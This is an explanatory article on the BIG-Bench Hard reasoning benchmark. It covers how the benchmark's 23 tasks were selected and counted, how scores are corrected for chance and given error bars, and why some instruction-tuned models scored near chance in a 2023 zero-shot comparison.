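# BIG-Bench Hard: which reasoning tasks stay difficult for zero-shot instruction-tuned language models, and why

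## What is BIG-Bench Hard, and how was it built?

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a benchmark that tests how well language models reason, using a fixed set of questions with known answers. Its 23 tasks include evaluating logical expressions, sorting words and spotting sarcasm. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from a far larger collection called BIG-Bench, keeping only tasks on which no language model's reported score had yet beaten the average human rater's. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developers often include BBH in their model reports as a stress test for reasoning.

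### Models, prompts and answers

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, and it can write whole passages by predicting one word after another. At this stage, it tends to continue a text rather than respond to it, so it may follow a quiz question with more quiz questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning.

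A prompt is the text given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and instructions but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt also contains a few solved examples, usually three for BBH, from which the model can infer what the task is and what an answer should look like. The examples don't change the model itself, so each new prompt has to include them again.

Responses also come in two forms. A direct answer gives only the final answer, while a step-by-step answer, or chain of thought, sets out intermediate reasoning first. In one BBH question, the model has to evaluate `not ( ( not not True ) )`. The direct answer is "False". A step-by-step answer would first establish that the two inner negations cancel, which makes the bracket True, and then apply the remaining "not" to reach False.

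### BIG-Bench and its human raters

BIG-Bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) was a community project with 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The subjects include biology, physics, common sense, logic puzzles and social bias. The tasks also differ in size and in how a program scores them, which mattered when Suzgun and colleagues later chose among them.

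Kearns writes that relevant human experts evaluated all the tasks, to check the problems and to provide a human score for comparison. The word "all" is doubtful, because one step in building BBH removed tasks that had no human score. If the rest of the description is right, the raters were not a random sample of the public, so "the average human" is a misleading paraphrase of "the average rater".

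An average-rater score is the mean accuracy of the people who took the task, measured against the benchmark's own answer key. The best people can score much higher. *Lion* (2023), a paper on training small models to imitate ChatGPT, reproduces both average and top human scores for AGIEval, a different benchmark that draws on admission tests and similar exams. The average test-taker scores 67.1% and the top test-takers 93.8%. On the law school questions the average is 56% and the top score is 91%, so a model could pass the average there and still be far behind a good candidate.

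The score also depends on whether people accept the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked this for nine benchmarks, seven of them BIG-Bench tasks, in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They drew 30 questions from each benchmark and recruited 117 people online through Prolific to rate every answer option from 0 to 100. On average, participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. Agreement reached 88% on simple ethical questions but fell to 45% on telling supportive from unsupportive remarks, where guessing would give 50%. In that task, the key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it a mean rating of 69.4, where 100 is definitely supportive.

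Ying and colleagues picked those seven tasks because they depend on subjective judgement, and none of them is in BBH, so the 69.7% does not apply to BBH. Some BBH tasks have the same underlying problem, though, since no one can prove that one misspelling of a band's name is funnier than another, or that a typical person would call a given act intentional. But the answers to Boolean expressions follow from rules, so a rater who disagrees with a correctly computed key has made a mistake. A rater score of, say, 75% might therefore reflect disputed answers on one task and lapses of attention on another.

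Unfamiliar notation can also lower human scores. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), a survey study of how people predict a model's abilities from its earlier answers, left out five BBH tasks that its authors judged difficult for people to understand: Boolean expressions, word sorting, geometric shapes, salient translation error detection and Dyck languages (a task about nested brackets). The paper names a sixth, DROP, but that is a separate reading test and not one of the 23 BBH tasks. The authors did not measure comprehension, but someone who has never seen the drawing commands in an image file could plausibly do badly on geometric shapes even if they reason well.

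### How 204 tasks became 23

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists, in order, the exclusions that Suzgun and colleagues applied. The first exclusion removed tasks with more than three subtasks. Two of the remaining tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, have exactly three subtasks each, one for each size.

Next they dropped tasks with fewer than 103 examples, probably so that at least 100 would remain for testing after three were used as solved examples in the prompt. Kearns gives the requirement as more than 100 examples.

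The next filter removed tasks without a human-rater score, which the final comparison needs. Another removed tasks whose metric was neither multiple choice nor exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the expected text. This second exclusion keeps scoring simple but leaves out tasks such as summarising or explaining, where many different responses could be good.

Suzgun and colleagues filtered for difficulty last. They compared the best reported model result on each remaining task with the average human rater's score and dropped the tasks where the model scored higher, which left 23.

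Schaeffer and colleagues slightly overstate the selection when they call these the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench, because a task that every model failed could still be excluded for having only 90 examples or needing a free-text metric. The selection also depended on whether the best model scored below the average rater, not on how low the model's score was. A task would be dropped if the best model scored 30% and the average rater 25%, but kept if they scored 85% and 95%. Tasks therefore didn't need near-random model scores to be included, although *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025), a study of a prompting method, describes the chosen tasks as often ones where models performed near random.

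The selection steps also didn't test for shortcuts, which are ways to find the right answer without the intended reasoning. Epoch AI describes the problems as crafted to avoid shortcuts, and this is true of at least one task. In tracking shuffled objects, a game in which players swap things, every player takes part in at least one swap and the same two players never swap twice in a row, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). But such safeguards depended on whoever wrote the original task, and a task without them could pass every selection step.

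### Counting the tasks and the questions

Papers give the size of BBH as either 23 or 27 tasks, and both counts are correct. Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each have versions with three, five and seven objects. The public files store each version separately, so these two tasks become six subsets and the total rises from 23 to 27. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* calls the 27-part version an expanded set, but it has the same content as the 23-task version.

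Suzgun and colleagues randomly sampled up to 250 questions from each subset. Twenty-four subsets have the full 250, and the other three have fewer: causal judgement has 187, snarks (the sarcasm task) has 178 and penguins in a table has 146. The total is 6,511 questions.

Some papers give counts that don't quite match that total. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 6,511, but its breakdown lists 248 sports questions instead of the full set's 250 and adds up to 6,509. Zollicoffer and colleagues report 250 examples per task and 6,511 in total, which is consistent only if "task" means subset and we ignore the three small ones.

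The 23 rows in *Lion*'s BBH results table are the multiple-choice subsets, not the benchmark's 23 tasks. The table includes all 27 subsets except the four in which the model has to produce its own answer: Dyck languages, multistep arithmetic, object counting and word sorting. Kearns works with 19 tasks because the thesis uses data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, which lacks complete results for Dyck languages, multistep arithmetic, word sorting and salient translation error detection. Kearns then merges the three sizes of each of the two multi-size tasks.

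A model's average score depends on whether tasks, subsets or questions are weighted equally. Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects are 2 of the 23 tasks, so they make up about 9% of an average over tasks, but 22% of an average over the 27 subsets and 23% of an average over all questions. A model that is bad at tracking shuffled objects therefore loses more when subsets or questions are weighted equally than when tasks are.

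### What the tasks ask

BBH has no official grouping of its tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish algorithmic tasks, such as Boolean expressions, from more traditional language tasks, such as date understanding. *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation* (2024), a paper on producing training data for small models, sorts the tasks into four groups: ten for logic, seven for common sense, three for mathematics and three for world knowledge. It puts word sorting under logic and geometric shapes under mathematics, though both placements are debatable.

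The table below groups the tasks by what solving them requires. Algorithmic tasks can be solved by following a fixed procedure. Logical tasks require an inference from facts in the question. Linguistic tasks require a sense of grammar, reference, meaning or tone, and the remaining tasks require judgement or knowledge of the world. The option counts come from Kearns, except for the free-answer tasks, translation errors and the separate sizes of the two multi-size tasks.

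| Task | What the model must do | Options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic** | *Example: `not ( ( not not True ) )` is False.* | | |
| Boolean expressions | Evaluate a formula made of True, False, "and", "or" and "not" | 2 | 250 |
| Dyck languages | Complete a sequence of nested brackets | free answer | 250 |
| Geometric shapes | Name the shape that a line of drawing commands produces | up to 11 | 250 |
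| Multistep arithmetic | Calculate the value of a long expression | free answer | 250 |
| Navigate | Decide whether a series of moves leads back to the start | 2 | 250 |
| Object counting | Count the items of one kind in a list of possessions | free answer | 250 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Say who holds what after a series of swaps | 3, 5 or 7 | 750 |
| Web of lies | Decide whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth | 2 | 250 |
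| Word sorting | Put a list of words in alphabetical order | free answer | 250 |
| **Logical** | *Example: Eve finished above Amy and Eli below Amy, so Eli came last.* | | |
| Date understanding | Work out a date from a short description | up to 6 | 250 |
| Formal fallacies | Decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises | 2 | 250 |
| Logical deduction | Put objects in order from clues | 3, 5 or 7 | 750 |
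| Penguins in a table | Answer a question about a small table of penguins | 5 | 146 |
| Reasoning about colored objects | Answer a question about the colours of things on a surface | up to 18 | 250 |
| Temporal sequences | Find the free slot in a person's day | 4 | 250 |
| **Linguistic** | *Example: "terrible rubber ship" is the right order, "rubber terrible ship" is not.* | | |
| Disambiguation QA | Say whom a pronoun refers to, or that it is ambiguous | 3 | 250 |
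| Hyperbaton | Pick the sentence with the correct adjective order | 2 | 250 |
| Salient translation error detection | Identify the kind of error in a translation | multiple choice | 250 |
| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic one of two similar sentences | 2 | 178 |
| **Judgement or knowledge** | *Example: "whitesnape" is the humorous edit of the band name "whitesnake".* | | |
| Causal judgement | Predict how a typical person would answer a question about cause or intent | 2 | 187 |
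| Movie recommendation | Pick a film similar to those in a list | up to 6 | 250 |
| Ruin names | Pick the small change that makes a name funny | up to 6 | 250 |
| Sports understanding | Decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 2 | 250 |

Under this division, the algorithmic and logical tasks contain 4,646 of the 6,511 questions, or 71%. A single BBH average therefore mostly measures how well a model follows procedures and draws inferences from given facts. Questions about humour, sarcasm and sport affect it much less.

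The option counts need some care because the number of options can vary between questions in the same task. Kearns lists six options for date understanding, but *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) prints a date question with five. For movie recommendation, the task description mentions four options and Kearns lists six. The sample question in the same thesis has five because the title of one film, *Tetsuo, the Ironman*, is split into two options, "Tetsuo" and "the Ironman".

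These details affect how to interpret a score, because the number of options determines the chance rate, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance rate falls from 50% with two options to under 6% with 18. Kearns lists each of the two multi-size tasks once, with seven options, which implies a chance rate of 14.3%. But each task has three equal subsets, with three, five and seven objects and as many options, so guessing would score 22.5% on average.

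The format can change too. In the original files, object counting has no options, and the model has to give a number. On the OpenLLM Leaderboard, where every task is multiple choice, it has 19 options. The leaderboard's software counts the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model always gives one of the options. In the free-answer version, it can reply with a sentence, a list or nothing usable.

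### Hard for the models of 2022

The "Hard" in the name refers to a result from 2022. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models internal to Google. Schaeffer and colleagues specify that these models scored below the average human rater when asked directly. The name by itself therefore doesn't show whether a task is hard for current models or under other ways of prompting.

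Suzgun and colleagues selected tasks for BBH by model scores, which do not explain why the models failed. A low score can come from weak reasoning, missing knowledge, a misread question or a disputed answer key. BBH includes both a task about film taste and a task about nested brackets, and there is no reason to expect one explanation to fit both.

Selecting tasks by score also means that some will have made the cut because the best model had an unlucky run or a poor prompt. A new test of an equally able model would then tend to look like progress. The effect on any one task is probably modest. For 250 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves a score, is about 3 percentage points. For the 146 penguin questions it is about 4. Bad luck might therefore explain why BBH includes a task on which models trailed people by 2 points,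 but not one on which they trailed by 20.

Benchmarks like BBH quickly become outdated. The second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard used BBH as one of six tests and had results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Kearns reports that its creators called the leaderboard obsolete because models were improving at reasoning and acting as agents, abilities the six tests did not assess.

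### Written for prompts with solved examples

BBH was a few-shot benchmark from the start. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that its tasks were selected using results from few-shot prompts, and that each task comes with two sets of these prompts, one for direct answers and one for step-by-step answers. The step-by-step set puts three hand-written examples before every question, and each example contains its own question, chain of reasoning and answer.

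Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the step-by-step prompts for three tasks, and the BBH team confirmed them. In multistep arithmetic, −41 is miswritten as −61 partway through a multiplication, although the product given, 123, is correct for −41. In navigate, a step that should end at (0, 0) ends at (0, 7). In web of lies, the name "Vina" is misspelt as "Vine".

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by rewriting the reasoning in the examples so that it was nonsense but still reached the right answers. One altered example argues that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. They ran the prompts on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Averaged over the BBH tasks, the examples with sound reasoning gave the highest accuracy. The nonsensical ones came close behind, and both did better than prompts for direct answers. This suggests that much of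 the benefit comes from something other than valid logic, possibly the layout of the answer or the writing out of steps before the conclusion. However, the experiment covers only one model and one set of rewritten examples, and the ranking differed from task to task.

A zero-shot prompt removes all of that, and researchers differ in what they put in its place. Khanmohammadi and colleagues add only the labels "Question" and "Answer". Zollicoffer and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step and give its final answer on the last line in a set form. Neither prompt specifies that the answer should be "yes" or "no" for sports understanding and "valid" or "invalid" for formal fallacies, so the model has to guess when the question does not make this clear. A zero-shot model can therefore lose marks for reasoning badly or for giving a correct answer in a form that the scoring program does not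 recognise.

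## On which tasks did instruction-tuned models score no better than guessing?

*Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper on teaching small models to reason, tested nine instruction-tuned models on most of BBH without giving them solved examples. None did better than guessing on web of lies or causal judgement, and only GPT-4 did on formal fallacies. GPT-4 scored higher on web of lies (51.6%) than on geometric shapes (44.8%), but guessing would get about half of the web of lies questions right and only about one in eleven of the geometric shapes questions.

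### Correcting a score for guessing

Let a be a model's accuracy and c the chance rate, which is one divided by the number of options. The chance-corrected score is then

(a − c) / (1 − c)

Guessing gives 0 on this scale, a perfect score gives 1, and anything worse than guessing is negative. The formula assumes that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers on a two-option task, but 50% on a five-option task.

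The picture is crude, because a model can also rule out some options and guess among the others. In tracking shuffled objects with seven objects, a model that always narrowed the choice to two and then guessed would score 50%. Its corrected score would be 0.42, even though it guessed on every question. It's safer to read the corrected score as a position between chance and a perfect score than as the share of questions a model answered without guessing.

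Hugging Face adopted this correction for the second version of its OpenLLM Leaderboard. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* illustrates the reason with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After correction, with negative values set to 0, A's scores become 0 and 4 and B's become 10 and 0, so B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

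BBH needs this correction subset by subset because the chance rates differ so much. When Ilyasch2 asked how to reproduce the leaderboard's figures in *Raw results to normalized results*, the leaderboard's staff replied that they correct each subtask separately, set any score below chance to 0 and then average. Averaging before correcting can mislead. GPT-4's three tracking scores average 58.3%, and correcting that average with the seven-object chance rate of 14.3% gives 0.51. Correcting each size with its own rate and then averaging gives 0.46.

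Setting negative scores to 0 hides the difference between a model that scores slightly below chance and one that gets nearly everything wrong. It also gives random guessing a small positive score on average, about 0.025 on a two-option task with 250 questions. The corrected scores below are therefore left negative where they fall below 0.

The correction removes only the advantage of having few options. In an earlier experiment, Kearns found that, even after this correction, the task a question came from still helped predict whether models got it right. Two tasks with the same corrected score may not be equally hard for a person or for another model.

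### How far luck can carry a guesser

Guessing can score slightly above the chance rate by luck, so a small margin over that rate is weak evidence that a model did better than guessing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p over n right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score covers about 95% of the variation due to chance.

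We estimate the range of scores from guessing by setting p to the chance rate. With two options and 250 questions, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a guesser will usually score between 43.8% and 56.2%. To be distinguishable from guessing, a score has to exceed about 39% with three options and about 19% with seven. Causal judgement has only 187 questions, which raises its two-option threshold to 57.2%.

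Correcting a score also increases its margin of error, because the correction divides by 1 − c. On a two-option task the margin doubles, so about 6 points either way on the raw score becomes about 0.12 on the corrected scale, which is large when the corrected score is close to 0.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that the usual error bars are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations of 100-question tests, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable with few questions or extreme scores. For a BBH subset, the choice matters little when the score is near 50%, and both methods put GPT-4's accuracy on web of lies between roughly 45% and 58%. The choice matters more for scores near 0% or 100%. WizardLM-13B, one of the nine models, got none of the 250 formal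 fallacies questions right, so the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.5%.

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that each subtask needs its own error bar, because questions in different subtasks come from different pools. BBH's total of 6,511 questions therefore doesn't make its result on the web of lies subtask any more precise.

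Trying more prompts also makes the best score more likely to beat chance by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, tried up to 200 few-shot prompts with each of six small models on 16 BIG-Bench tasks, kept the best score and compared it with the best of equally many random guessers. Of the 255 results above the ordinary chance rate, 56 did not beat this stricter baseline. The BIG-Bench version of formal fallacies tied for the most such failures, with 12 out of 18 results.

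Mitra and colleagues used one basic prompt, so the ordinary threshold is fair for any single model, but it is too lenient for the best of the nine. If nine models all guessed on 250 two-option questions, the highest score would average about 54.7%. The best result on web of lies, GPT-4's 51.6%, is below that.

These thresholds are based on a guesser that picks every option equally often. A model that always answers "no" scores the percentage of correct answers that are "no", which could be 55% on an unbalanced task. So a score well above the threshold is evidence against random guessing, but it doesn't prove that the model reasoned.

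### The 2023 comparison

Seven of the nine models had 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat and the independently trained WizardLM were each tested with 13 and 70 billion parameters, Microsoft's Orca 1 with 13 billion, and Microsoft's Orca 2 with 7 and 13 billion. Orca 1 was built on an older LLaMA model, and its figures here come from a rerun by Mitra and colleagues, not from the original Orca paper. The other two models were OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and GPT-4, which the researchers used through Microsoft's Azure service.

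Mitra and colleagues prompted each model to choose one of the options and state its final answer at the end. The prompt contained no solved examples and no request to think step by step, but the model could reason before answering. The system message, which holds standing instructions and precedes the user's question, was empty. Mitra and colleagues also ran the Orca 2 models with a system message instructing them to be cautious, but the figures below come from the runs with an empty one, so that all nine models are compared under the same conditions.

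Every model used greedy decoding, which means it always output the next word or word fragment it gave the highest probability. This removes the random variation between runs that comes from sampling, but the scores are still uncertain because they depend on which questions happen to be in the test.

The results cover 23 subsets, although the captions in the paper's appendix go up to 24. These are the same multiple-choice subsets as in the *Lion* results, so the four free-answer tasks are missing. The comparison therefore can't show whether models could do those four, and free answers have no simple chance rate for comparison.

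### Tracking objects and naming shapes

In tracking shuffled objects, guessing gives 33.3% with three objects, 20% with five and 14.3% with seven. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B scored 31.2%, 14.4% and 16.4%, so it showed no sign of following the swaps with any number of objects. ChatGPT scored 45.2%, 32.8% and 32.4%, so it did better than guessing each time but still got more than half of the questions wrong. GPT-4 scored 64.4%, 60.0% and 50.4%.

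Part of the large drop in ChatGPT's and GPT-4's raw scores on the larger versions comes from the chance rate, which falls as the number of options increases. Corrected for chance, ChatGPT's scores are 0.18, 0.16 and 0.21, which is practically flat, and GPT-4's are 0.47, 0.50 and 0.42. Logical deduction also comes in three sizes with the same chance rates, but GPT-4's corrected score on that task does decline, from 0.81 with three objects to 0.60 with five and 0.44 with seven.

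Model size doesn't explain the tracking results well. WizardLM-70B has the same base model as LLaMA-2-Chat-70B but scored 51.2%, 52.4% and 52.8% on the three versions of the task, close to GPT-4 on the seven-object version. Even WizardLM-13B scored clearly above chance on all three. The difference between the two 70-billion-parameter models must come from their later training or from how they responded to this prompt, but the scores alone don't show which.

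On geometric shapes, where chance is about 9%, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 10.8%, ChatGPT 20.8% and GPT-4 44.8%. The threshold for doing better than guessing is 12.7%, so the LLaMA model's score could come from guessing. ChatGPT scored above the threshold even though it named about four in five shapes incorrectly.

The correction for GPT-4 on three of the tasks works out as follows:

- Web of lies: (0.516 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.03
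- Geometric shapes: (0.448 − 0.091) / 0.909 = 0.39
- Tracking seven objects: (0.504 − 0.143) / 0.857 = 0.42

Web of lies has the highest raw score of the three tasks and is the closest to guessing. The gap between web of lies and the other two is too large to be luck, since the margin of error is about 0.12 for web of lies and 0.07 for the others. The difference between geometric shapes and seven-object tracking is well within those margins.

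### The tasks in order of corrected score

The table lists the subsets from lowest to highest by GPT-4's corrected score. "Threshold" is the raw score a model must exceed to do clearly better than guessing, and the last column counts how many of the nine models exceeded it. Scores and thresholds are percentages.

| Subset | Chance | Threshold | LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected | Models above threshold |
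|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 50 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 46.0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Web of lies | 50 | 56.2 | 9.2 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Disambiguation QA | 33.3 | 39.2 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 40.4 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Formal fallacies | 50 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Hyperbaton | 50 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 78.4 | 68.8 | 0.38 | 6 |
| Geometric shapes | about 9 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 20.8 | 44.8 | 0.39 | 7 |
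| Tracking, 7 objects | 14.3 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 32.4 | 50.4 | 0.42 | 6 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 14.3 | 18.6 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 52.0 | 0.44 | 9 |
| Tracking, 3 objects | 33.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 20 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 32.8 | 60.0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Sports understanding | 50 | 56.2 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 78.8 | 0.58 | 6 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 20 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 46.0 | 67.6 | 0.60 | 9 |
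| Date understanding | about 17 | 21.3 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 0.63 | 9 |
| Movie recommendation | about 17 | 21.3 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Ruin names | about 17 | 21.3 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 75.6 | 0.71 | 9 |
| Snarks | 50 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 0.72 | 9 |
| Navigate | 50 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 86.4 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33.3 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 65.6 | 87.2 | 0.81 | 9 |
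| Boolean expressions | 50 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Reasoning about colored objects | about 6 | 8.4 | 48.8 | 60.4 | 88.4 | 0.88 | 9 |
| Penguins in a table | 20 | 26.5 | 45.9 | 71.2 | 92.5 | 0.91 | 9 |
| Temporal sequences | 25 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 64.0 | 95.6 | 0.94 | 7 |

The approximate chance rates are based on Kearns's option counts, which seem to be the most options any question in each task has, so the true rates may be slightly higher. If ruin names questions usually have four options, as the sample question does, GPT-4's corrected score drops from 0.71 to 0.67, which hardly changes the order. Salient translation error detection is left out because Kearns gives no option count for it, but GPT-4's 59.6% on that task would beat guessing even if there were only two options.

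The last column is somewhat uncertain because it rests on 198 separate comparisons. If every model had guessed on every question, about five results would still have passed their thresholds by luck. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B passes the threshold on the navigate task by one question.

### The four tasks nearest to chance

Web of lies presents a chain of claims about who is telling the truth. In Kearns's example, Fidel is known to be truthful. Jerry vouches for Fidel and Vina vouches for Jerry, but Millicent accuses Vina of lying, and Raymond accuses Millicent of lying. Jerry, Vina and Raymond are therefore truthful, and Millicent is lying. The task uses the same logic as Boolean expressions, where GPT-4 scored 92.4%, so its trouble with web of lies can't be explained simply by a failure to understand "not".

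A model can also score near chance while judging most links in the chain correctly. One mistake flips the final answer, and a second flips it back. A model that judged each of four links correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get the final answer right only 56% of the time, which is too close to 50% to reliably distinguish from guessing with 250 questions. The 2023 scores are therefore consistent with models either ignoring the chain or following it unreliably.

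Later open models improved on web of lies, but model size seems to have been a poor predictor of their scores. Across 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, Kearns found that size accounted for 12% of the variation in web of lies scores, the lowest figure of 19 tasks. The highest was 52%, for ruin names. The leaderboard scores answers differently, so these figures don't directly confirm the 2023 results.

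The causal judgement task asks how a typical person would answer questions about a story. In one story, Frank wants to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips and the shot goes wild. The bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour anyway. The keyed answer is that Frank did not shoot him intentionally. GPT-4 scored 46.0%, which is slightly below chance but within the range expected from guessing. All three Orca models scored 54.5%, or 102 out of 187. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if each model gave the same answer to nearly every question. The low scores could reflect poor reasoning, or reasonable views about intention that differ from the key.

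On formal fallacies, GPT-4 scored 58.8%, which is slightly better than guessing and probably not luck, since a guesser would do that well in only about three tests out of a thousand. ChatGPT scored 50.8%, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Several other models scored far below chance, possibly because some of their answers were unreadable.

Only GPT-4 scored near chance on Disambiguation QA. Its 40.4% was the lowest score of the nine models, while Orca 1, a far smaller model, had the highest at 72.0%. GPT-4 scored 16 points below ChatGPT, a gap too large to be explained by the sample of questions, because two equally able models would rarely differ by more than about 9 points on 250 questions.

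One possible reason is that GPT-4 was more likely to call a pronoun ambiguous. In Kearns's example, "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off", the keyed answer is that the chief took the day off, but a careful reader could well choose "ambiguous". Mitra and colleagues noticed something similar on LAMBADA, a test in which models fill in a missing word. GPT-4 often replied that the passage didn't contain enough information, and was marked wrong. They did not check whether this also happened in disambiguation QA, so this explanation is still a guess.

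### The tasks that were already easy

GPT-4 scored more than 92% on each of temporal sequences, penguins in a table and Boolean expressions. The questions in these tasks contain all the necessary facts, and a short, orderly search or calculation gives the answer. But the same is true of web of lies and tracking shuffled objects, so having all the facts in the prompt wasn't enough to make a task easy.

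GPT-4's best tasks were not easy for every model. On temporal sequences, LLaMA-2-Chat-70B scored 32.4%, barely above guessing, while GPT-4 scored 95.6%. On navigate, ChatGPT scored 50.8%, no better than guessing, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. ChatGPT already did well on Boolean expressions, scoring 90.4% to LLaMA-2-Chat-70B's 46.4%.

On date understanding and movie recommendation, LLaMA-2-Chat-70B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all had corrected scores between 0.60 and 0.66. These are well above guessing, but the strongest model had almost no advantage over the weakest. For movie recommendation, this could reflect disagreement over which film is most similar. Date questions depend less on taste, so it is more likely that the models made the same kind of mistake or that the questions were faulty.

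### What guessing contributes to the average

Eight of the 22 subsets in the table have only two options, and guessing would average about 31% across all 22. Across the same 22 subsets, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B averaged 34% (an average corrected score of −0.01), LLaMA-2-Chat-70B 45% (0.18), ChatGPT 56% (0.35) and GPT-4 69% (0.54).

LLaMA-2-Chat-13B averaged −0.01 because scores well above chance on date understanding, snarks and colored objects cancelled out scores far below chance on navigate, causal judgement and formal fallacies, not because it scored near chance on every task. The leaderboard sets negative scores to 0, which would raise the model's average to 0.13.

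*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaces each BBH task with a harder one, partly to lower the high score that random guessing gets on BBH. It attributes that high score to BBH's small range of possible answers. Random guessing scores 8.4% on the new suite, which leaves more room to tell weak models apart.

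## How much of a low score comes from the prompt and from how the answer is read?

In the 2023 comparison, WizardLM-13B got none of the formal fallacies questions right, although guessing would get about half of them. Weak reasoning alone doesn't produce a score that low, so the most likely cause is that the scoring program found no usable answer in most of the replies. The wording of the instructions also changes scores, typically by a few points and sometimes by more than ten. But neither effect easily explains why GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about 50% on web of lies.

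### Two ways of reading an answer

In answer extraction, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the final answer. Option-probability scoring, which the OpenLLM Leaderboard uses, takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write.

Mitra and colleagues include a question from the tracking task that shows the difference. Alice has a brown ball, Bob a black one, Claire a white one, Dave a yellow one and Eve a purple one. Claire and Dave swap, then Alice and Eve, then Dave and Bob, then Alice and Eve again, and finally Claire and Eve. Alice's two swaps with Eve cancel out, so she ends with the brown ball, option A.

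Orca-2-13B went through the swaps one by one and ended with "Final Answer: (A) brown ball". An extraction program finds the words "Final Answer", reads the A and marks the reply correct. It doesn't check the reasoning, which contains mistakes. In the third swap, for example, the model has Dave give Bob the yellow ball, which Dave had already given to Claire.

Option-probability scoring uses the model's probabilities for the next word before the model has written anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives 92% to "Let's", because it is about to reason step by step, 3% to B, 2% to A and 1% to each of the other letters. The program ignores "Let's", picks B and marks the answer wrong, although the same model got the same question right by the other method.

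Extracting an answer from the model's text can fail to find one. If the model had replied "She ends up with the ball she started with", a person would understand, but a program looking for a letter or the words "brown ball" would mark the reply wrong. Option-probability scoring always produces one of the options, so a model that guesses still scores at about the chance rate, but the model cannot work through the problem before answering.

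Extraction rules also differ between tests. Mitra and colleagues searched for many phrases, such as "So, the answer is" and "Final option:", and then for the option's letter or exact text. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* instructed models to finish with "The answer is:" and only the letter. Its program accepts four versions of that phrase, removes bold type and ignores anything after a line break, but the remaining text must match the answer key almost exactly. "The answer is: (A) brown ball" should therefore pass under the first set of rules and fail under the second.

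### Scores too low for guessing

WizardLM-13B's zero was not an isolated case. The table gives the percentage scores of four models from the 2023 comparison on the eight two-option tasks. Guessing usually gives a score between about 43% and 57%.

| Task | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | WizardLM-13B | WizardLM-70B | Orca-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 13.9 | 1.1 | 41.2 | 54.5 |
| Navigate | 14.4 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 53.6 |
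| Formal fallacies | 25.2 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Web of lies | 25.6 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 46.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 34.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Sports understanding | 39.6 | 64.0 | 40.4 | 66.0 |
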